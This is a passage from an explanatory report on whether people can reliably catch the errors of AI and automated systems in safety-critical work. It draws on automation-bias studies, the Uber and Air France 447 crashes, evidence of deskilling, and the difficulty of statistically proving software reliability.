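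The evidence for this theory is mixed. A fix that Microsoft had begun rolling out over the summer introduced its defect, which fits the theory fairly well, but the FAA's trouble began with a planned equipment upgrade, which doesn't fit. The US director of national intelligence said there was so far no sign that the outages were related.

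## Do people catch the machine's errors?

People are the usual safeguard against an AI system's mistakes. In the control-room tool that Kroposki describes, the operator approves or rejects each proposal, and in colonoscopy the doctor decides what to remove. How much safety this adds depends on how often people notice the AI's errors. In experiments, they miss many of them, including errors on cases they would have judged correctly without the AI.

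### Silence and bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. FirstEnergy's operators made this error in 2003 when their alarm program stalled and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, for instance by shutting down a healthy pump because a diagnostic tool reported a fault in it. Complacency is the related habit of checking automated equipment too little because it usually works.

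In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a laboratory monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those participants did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong prompts when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research up to that point and traced much of people's failure to catch automation errors to attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

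### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

If an AI system got one recommendation in 1,000 wrong and each took a minute to check, an operator who checked them all would spend nearly 17 hours for every error found. Most people would start to check less, and nothing would go wrong for a long time.

Better automation can make people worse at supervising it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, summarized by Harvard, recruiters with a visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more.

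A more accurate AI can be safer even if operators miss a larger share of its errors. If an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations and operators miss 30% of them, three errors get through. If a better AI makes one error in 1,000 and operators miss such errors 90% of the time, an average of 0.9 get through. But an engineer who assumed that operators would still miss only 30% would expect 0.3, underestimating the risk by a factor of three. NASA training slides make a similar point about automation in general: the more work it does, the more it helps when it performs correctly and the more trouble it causes when it fails.

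### A safety driver in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A person sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

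The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. Its managers could review recordings of drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

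Uber could justify the one-second pause only because a person was there to brake, and that person was supervising a car that usually drove without help. Each safeguard was weaker because the other existed, so an engineer who treated them as independent would have overestimated their combined protection.

This is one crash, and a driver watching television is an extreme case. Controlled experiments are better evidence of how people perform when they are trying to do the job.

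### Nurses and the red bar

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten real intensive-care cases from the past. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated how concerned they were on a scale up to 10. They worked under four conditions:

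- without AI;
- with an AI prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that participants performed 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

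The percentages compare the change in participants' concern with the gap between their average ratings for emergencies and other patients when they had no AI. They don't count wrong decisions, so performance can be more than 100% worse. If participants without AI gave emergencies an average of 7 and other patients an average of 3, the gap would be four points. A 60% improvement would then be a shift of 2.4 points in the right direction. A 100% decline would be a shift of four points in the wrong direction, enough to give an emergency patient the score of a stable one.

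Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants who saw a misleading AI prediction got some cases wrong that participants handled easily without the AI. They followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Annotations shown with the prediction had very little influence, even when the data they highlighted did not support it. Annotations shown on their own had a similar but weaker effect than predictions.

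Average results would hide most of this. If nine predictions in ten were of the best kind and one was of the worst, the midpoints (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%) would still average out to a 43% improvement. But extra certainty about nine patients whom nurses would mostly have judged correctly anyway does not make up for overlooking the tenth.

The study provides little evidence about experienced staff, because nearly all the participants were students and only twelve were licensed nurses. Participants also could not go to the bedside and look at the patient. Morey and colleagues developed the testing method that they recommend based on these results.

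### Which errors people notice

An online experiment with 2,784 participants gives a better idea of which mistakes people notice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed people tables from company reports with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure attributed to an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error.

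Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31%, although the rules were on the screen. This is a concern for industrial uses, where the dangerous errors are often of this third kind. If ash in the river makes a coagulant dose wrong, the dose still looks like any other, and the operator has to understand the chemistry to question it.

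People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and attitude predicted performance better than age or sex. However, only 1,230 participants filled in the attitude survey. Participants spent as long on wrong figures as on right ones, about 55 seconds, which suggests that they seldom suspected the wrong ones.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task from their own work. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen, and their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

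The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. In 29 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a correct AI estimate moved the expert from the wrong side to the right one. In 38, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate did the opposite. The AI still improved the estimates on average.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, and some experts might have changed their minds anyway. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11%.

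Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts did not abandon correct judgements more often under time pressure, but when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. Each average is based on only 19 cases.

### Do expertise and training protect people?

Pathologists who were more experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. Kahn and colleagues found a larger difference between 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants looked briefly at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

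In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are again based on all trials, including those where the advice was right. For trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap remains when the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

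Ignoring good advice can be just as dangerous as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. They report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the study counts everyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. Its 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the study counted all those rounds, the 45% includes some where the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch.

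Expertise therefore seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that experts are susceptible. Morey and colleagues are somewhat less hopeful, writing in AI Frontiers that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Expertise also protects operators only while they keep the skill to judge the plant without help.

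### What helps people catch more

Holding people accountable can help. In a second study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants made fewer automation-bias errors. But when Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% in the annotation experiment, they saw no improvement. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

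Participants in that experiment also rejected fewer of the AI's figures, and missed more of its errors, when they had to type in the right figure after each rejection. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a plant, though, missing an error and rejecting a correct figure may have very different consequences. Requiring operators to write a justification each time they override the AI, but not when they accept its advice, would push them towards accepting it.

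Showing uncertainty has helped some people. When Kahn and colleagues described an adviser as extensively tested, cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched in 11 to 12% of trials with either description. But a label like this describes the system as a whole, and an operator needs to know when a particular output is doubtful. Ohio State University reports that Morey's group wants machines to reveal where their model of the world is wrong, even when the machines cannot detect the error, which is a very demanding requirement. Displaying the raw data next to the output is an obvious first step, but the nurses had the raw data and were still swayed by the red bar. NASA's slides present a more optimistic view, that transparency can reduce the harm from automation failures.

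Another approach is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. All of Kahn and colleagues' participants did this, so their study cannot show whether it helped. Fogliato and colleagues compared both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who goes first?* (2022). Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore protects against bad advice, but it also means that people follow less of the good advice. It does little to prevent omission errors, because an operator can't record a judgement about a problem that nobody has noticed.

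The most promising remedy for those errors may be to give the work back to the operators from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* calls it well established that monitoring declines under automation and that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent this. A plant could switch off its AI alarm for one shift a week if the operators can run the plant safely without it.

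### From the screen to the control room

None of these experiments took place in the control room of a power grid or waterworks. They differ from one in ways that pull in both directions:

| | In the recent experiments | In a control room | Likely effect on catching errors there |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the AI is wrong | About half the time for the annotators, pathologists and cadets | Rarely, if the plant chose well | Harder |
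| Other work | None | Alarms, phone calls and other equipment | Harder |
| Duration | 10 to 20 cases | Years of shifts | Harder |
| Other evidence | Only what was on the screen | Separate instruments, colleagues and field crews | Easier |
| Stakes | Low | Possible deaths | Probably easier |

The first difference may matter most. People who have just seen several wrong answers have good reason to check the next one closely, yet the pathologists and annotators still missed many. An operator whose AI was last wrong eight months ago has less reason to check. The recent experiments also provide little evidence about whether people notice a problem when the AI stays silent, since participants always had an AI output to judge when the AI was on. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omission errors, the main danger with an alarm.

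An engineer who doubts a pressure reading can compare it with another gauge or send someone to the tank. But operators can also discount outside evidence, as FirstEnergy's did with what neighbouring utilities told them by phone.

A plant would have to measure how well its operators oversee the AI, because laws that require human oversight do not determine this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes field-testing, which evaluates a system in real operating conditions, as a complement to testing the model alone. For rare faults, a simulator is more practical, and the test need not take long. In the alarm example, the AI helped most when operators missed 5% of the upsets it failed to flag, and did not help when they missed 41%. If the plant staged 20 unflagged upsets in its simulator, it should expect about one miss in the first case and about eight in the second. Four or more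 misses would be a clear warning, because operators with a true miss rate of 5% would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so they watch more closely than they would on an ordinary night. A good result there shows what they can do when alert. To measure how often they catch errors on a quiet shift, the plant would have to insert harmless test signals into normal operation without telling them when.

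## Do people keep the skill to take over?

An operator who notices that an AI system has gone wrong still needs the skill to run the plant without it. Skill loss is a decline in someone's ability to do a task unaided because automation has taken it over and they no longer practice it. It is a separate problem from automation bias, since an operator who distrusts the system completely may still have forgotten how to work without it.

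### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account comes from a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about process plants and aircraft, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which means watching the automation and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. The routine work was also the operator's practice. Without it, hand control loses its timing, and knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall.
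3. Operators now take over only when something is wrong, so the cases left to them need more skill than the routine ones did.
4. The better the automation, the rarer these cases become, and the less prepared the operator is for each one.

Bainbridge illustrates the second step with an operator who moves a process to a new setting. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few small changes, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After years of only watching screens, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner again. In an emergency, they must also work out whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

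Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even a well-trained operator doesn't have that time when taking over suddenly.

The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have had. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice.

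Human skill matters most where stopping is dangerous or expensive and people have at least a few minutes to act, as when engineers restore a power grid. If a plant can stop safely and cheaply, Bainbridge would have it shut down automatically. Only automation can respond in time when a failure unfolds within seconds.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators but did not measure how quickly their skills decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and adds that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the expertise to supervise it. The paper does not measure this either, but it identifies a real difference from the automation of 1983, since AI can take over diagnosis and judgement as well as control.

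### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

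The left-hand display showed a false speed for only 29 seconds. In that time the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. It was soon close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while he kept pulling up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody in the cockpit recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

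The crash fits Bainbridge's account well. The automation handled the routine flying and handed over at the hardest moment, when the pilots had to work out what was happening from confusing instruments. But the crash is a better example of skill pilots never learned than of skill they lost. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). The first airliner each flew was the highly automated A320. The captain had learned on older types, but he did not identify the stall in almost three minutes either, perhaps because he had missed how it began.

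Other causes contributed. Investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said that "the startle effect and the emotional shock" explained the excessive control inputs, and that the lack of training made this worse. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had deficiencies and had begun replacing them two days before the crash, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The cockpit did not directly display the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The stall warning also stopped when the speed readings became invalid and came back after the pilot pushed the nose down, which could have made the right action seem wrong. A better-practised crew might have coped with these problems, but we can't tell from one accident how likely that was.

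### What pilots keep and what they lose

Studies of working pilots suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: the pilots' hand-flying was largely intact, but their thinking skills had declined more, including their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

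In a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. A veteran who has hardly flown lately may therefore do worse than a junior pilot who flies often. The study was observational, so some of the link may come from other differences between the pilots, such as the aircraft they fly.

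The two studies can both be right, even though Haslbeck and Hoermann's title says that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Casner's group compared kinds of skill, while Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with more and less practice. Hand-flying can fade in pilots who rarely do it and still fade less than diagnosis does. A precision approach also depends on accuracy, and a 1998 review that Gan and Gan cite found that people lose accuracy-based and cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

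The skills that seem to fade first are the ones control-room operators most need. When they take over a power grid or a waterworks, they mostly have to work out what has failed and choose what to do, which requires little dexterity.

Tools don't always weaken their users' skills, though. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But teachers who hand out calculators are still trying to teach mathematics, whereas a company installs an AI controller to run its plant. The plant's operators will learn only if somebody makes that a separate goal.

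### Two studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers a more direct test of AI's effect on skill, because researchers can measure what doctors find without AI, both before and after they have used it. Two studies did this and reached different results. One is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The other is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

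| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective: three months before and three months after AI arrived | Prospective: before, during and after a period with AI |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 3,274 without AI |
| Timing of the second test | While doctors were using AI in other procedures | After they had stopped using AI |
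| Measure | Share of patients with at least one adenoma | Share of procedures that found a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant |

The drop of six percentage points in Poland has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the drop remained after adjustment for other factors. But the patients examined before AI was introduced differed from those examined afterward in ways that affect detection, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking. Margondai and colleagues raise both objections and add that neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

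The Norwegian study followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it could easily have missed a small decline. Pedersen and colleagues planned it to detect a change of five percentage points, which required 688 procedures per phase in each group. The less experienced doctors performed only 476 in the last phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer. These doctors had also been gaining experience for well over a year by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

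The experienced group is the fairer comparison with Poland. These doctors performed over 1,000 procedures in each phase. A standard calculation gives about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point drop with that many procedures, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point drop. Both chances would be lower if the calculation accounted for differences between doctors. The group's confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of more than two, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish drop is unlikely in these doctors, but a loss half that size is quite possible.

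Even so, these doctors provide a weak test of dependence. Their detection rate did not rise when they had the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Each used it for between 100 and 312 procedures, a short exposure compared with a career.

The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, and most of the extra adenomas that AI finds are very small. If doctors had become worse only at spotting very small growths, the decline could appear in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one. That would also explain why detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly in Poland.

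Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the decline lasts only as long as doctors regularly use AI. A doctor who works with AI on most days might look less carefully on the others, but recover the habit within weeks of losing the tool. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of skill. It would still matter in a control room, because an AI system would probably fail during a period of routine use, like the one in the Polish study, and operators would not have weeks to readjust.

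The two studies make it plausible, but don't establish, that using AI temporarily worsens doctors' performance without it. They provide little evidence of a lasting loss of skill, but neither study followed doctors through years of use or included any who had learned the procedure with AI from the start.

### Why a better tool can leave a weaker crew

Gan and Gan's mathematical model shows why a well-run organization might stop paying for practice, even if its managers foresee that skills will fade and bear the full cost of every missed error.

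In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes breaks down. Their skill shrinks by 15% each period unless the organization pays for practice or training. The organization chooses the amount that minimizes the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors. Gan and Gan give each source of evidence a number and add them up:

total evidence = 0.25 (what untrained people can see) + trained skill + strength of the checker

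share of errors detected = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1.645 holds false alarms at 5%. Gan and Gan then compare three organizations that differ only in their checkers:

| Checker | Strength | Routine work kept as practice | Trained skill | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
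|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the total is 16.73 and staff detect 99.3% of errors. If they had kept the skill of the first organization, the total would be 21.37 and they would detect 99.9%. The organization stops paying for the extra practice because it would raise detection by only about half a percentage point while the checker works. When the checker fails, staff detect 21.5% of errors, but with that practice they would have detected 75%.

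The organization's choice can make sense. In the illustration, checkers are unavailable 20% of the time. Over the long run, the organization misses 8.8% of errors with a strong checker and 15.0% with a weak one. During breakdowns, it misses 41.3% if it had the strong checker and 23.0% if it had the weak one. That trade-off may be good for a software company if its errors are spread evenly over time, but it is much worse for a grid operator if the storm that cuts off the AI tool also brings down power lines.

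None of these percentages is a measurement. Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The result also depends on some assumptions:

- The checker substitutes for human skill. If it instead produced readings that only an expert could interpret, a better checker could make expertise more valuable.
- Skill fades without practice. If it barely faded in some task, the organization could stop practising and lose little.
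- The organization is free to cut practice, and does so whenever the savings exceed the expected harm.

Two further assumptions make the model optimistic. It assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. It also assumes that new training takes effect in the next period, which explains much of the quick recovery in the last column. Gan and Gan separately calculate the effect of a delay. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to help, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until the training helps.

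An organization can limit the drop by setting a minimum detection rate for breakdowns. In the illustration, a minimum of 50% adds nothing to the costs of the organizations with the weak and medium checkers and about 15% to the costs of the one with the strong checker. Accepting more false alarms during a breakdown also helps. If the organization with the strong checker allowed a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, with no extra training. In a plant, that would mean stopping or inspecting equipment more readily whenever the AI is off.

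### Do practice rules cover the right skill?

Nuclear and aviation regulators already set minimum requirements, mostly for how much operators and pilots practise rather than how well they perform. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test and rehearse specified emergencies every year. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

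Such a count can miss skills that pilots need in an emergency, as the Air France crash shows. In the three months before the crash, the co-pilot who was flying had logged 191 hours, eight take-offs and seven landings. The other two pilots had at least five take-offs and six landings each. The American rule did not apply to them, and BEA's figures combine the A330 with the related A340, but in raw numbers all three were well above the minimum. Landing practice could not teach them to recover from a stall at 38,000 feet. The same co-pilot had rehearsed a loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator four months before the crash, but he had not had the training in high-altitude hand-flying that he also needed.

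The rule for reactor operators has a similar weakness. It requires at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, but in a highly automated control room an operator could spend most of that time watching. The annual test and the rehearsed emergencies come closer to exercising the skill of taking over, but they cover only events that somebody has already thought of. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Trainers can partly get around this by using faults that they know about and the trainees don't, so that trainees practise diagnosing faults instead of recalling a procedure.

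Simulators can replace some of the lost routine work. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training that found repeated, focused practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. The simulator has to suit the skill. Bainbridge thought that a very simple one could teach how a process behaves, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel aren't enough to teach them to recognize a fault by how readings change over time.

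In a plant that adds AI, an ordinary shift would give operators poor practice at diagnosis because the AI would do much of it. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of work without the automated checker, regular unaided tests on new cases, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They calculate that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 healthy cases can reveal only large differences in skill, not the loss from a single period. If each case took half an hour in a simulator, one operator would need 100 hours to finish the test, so plants would probably have to pool results across a crew.

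Encouraging practice achieves less if no one records it. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. A plant could avoid that problem by logging the hours each operator works with the AI switched off.

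## How is safety-critical software shown to be safe, and does that work for AI?

Practising with the AI switched off prepares operators for its failures. Before anyone relies on the AI, engineers also have to judge how often it will fail. Assurance is the work of justifying confidence in that judgement. The simplest approach is to run the system and count its failures, but for the most critical software this would take far too long.

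### How long a test has to run

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at an average rate of *r* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is:

P(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−*r* × *t*)

A failure-free test of length *t* gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *r* if a system with failure rate *r* would pass it only one time in 20. Setting the probability of passing, e^(−*rt*), equal to 0.05 gives *t* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

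To show a failure rate below one in a million hours, the controller must therefore run for about three million hours, or 342 years, and to show a rate below one in a billion hours, it must run for 342,000 years.

A protection system acts only when called on, so engineers measure its reliability per demand (each time it is called on) instead of per hour. If it fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, this chance falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 demands without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. Engineers can stage these demands one after another, so the test is practical.

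Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets the same rule against the safety integrity levels. These are the amounts of failure-free operation needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function just qualifies for each level:

| Level | Demands | Hours | Years on a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 342 |
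| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to test a flight-control system whose maximum allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 units tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They noted that test budgets rarely cover more than ten units.

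Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed bugs along the way. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment on one program and extrapolated how its failure rate would fall as programmers removed bugs. The program would reach the target rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

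Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* without one. After a 1,000-hour test, for example, they should give even odds of another 1,000 hours without a failure. To claim a million hours after such a test, an engineer must have had good reasons for confidence before it began.

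It is reasonable to require a failure rate so low that no test can confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that fails once in a billion hours, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one failure. An airliner has many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

### What a fleet adds and an update takes away

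10,000 units in service would accumulate the same hours in 34 years instead of 342,000. But most of those hours would come after the public had started to depend on the system.

Road vehicles gather evidence faster still, because the human-driver benchmark is less demanding than the one for airliners. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, puts the distance at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are at the lower end of that range.

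Failure-free hours can be added together only if the system stays the same. If a fleet of 10,000 units runs all year without a failure, it gathers about 88 million hours, enough to show a failure rate below one in 29 million hours. If the supplier updates the software every month, each version runs for only about 7 million hours, enough to show a rate below one in 2.4 million. The earlier months still provide some evidence if the changes were small, but a bad fix can do any amount of harm. Littlewood and Strigini say the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

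Operating conditions also have to stay the same. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence, no matter how many hours the program ran without failure.

Someone also has to notice every failure. Records like Optus's national call totals could count bad hours as good ones.

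Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption of no change is usually wrong but defends the arithmetic as a best case. If a company lacks the evidence for its claim even when every mile counts in full, it certainly lacks it in the real world.

Testing works best for protection functions with modest reliability targets. Ladkin notes that many of these functions return to the same starting state after each use, which makes each demand independent of the next, as the formula requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published a study that used an automated test platform to estimate how often a digital safety system would fail on demand. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who could measure reliability this way but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

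Computers are now fast enough to simulate huge numbers of demands, but somebody still has to decide whether each response was right, and an error in the test equipment could make thousands of wrong responses look correct. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) regard this kind of doubt as increasingly important. They also found that requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, needed a failure probability below one in 10 million demands. A newer reactor design needed one below one in a billion, which would take three billion failure-free demands to show.

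### Controlling how the software is made

Testing cannot demonstrate the highest levels of reliability, so the standards mainly control how engineers develop the software. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions as a whole, but Ladkin points out that it sets none for the software in them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that such high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The main one, DO-178C, instead calls for more rigorous development as the possible harm increases, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (a failure could be catastrophic).

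For the tank's shutdown system, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers work out how the tank could burst and what the software must do to prevent it.
2. **Requirements.** They write this down precisely, for example that the valve must close within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. They also specify what happens if a transmitter sends an impossible reading.
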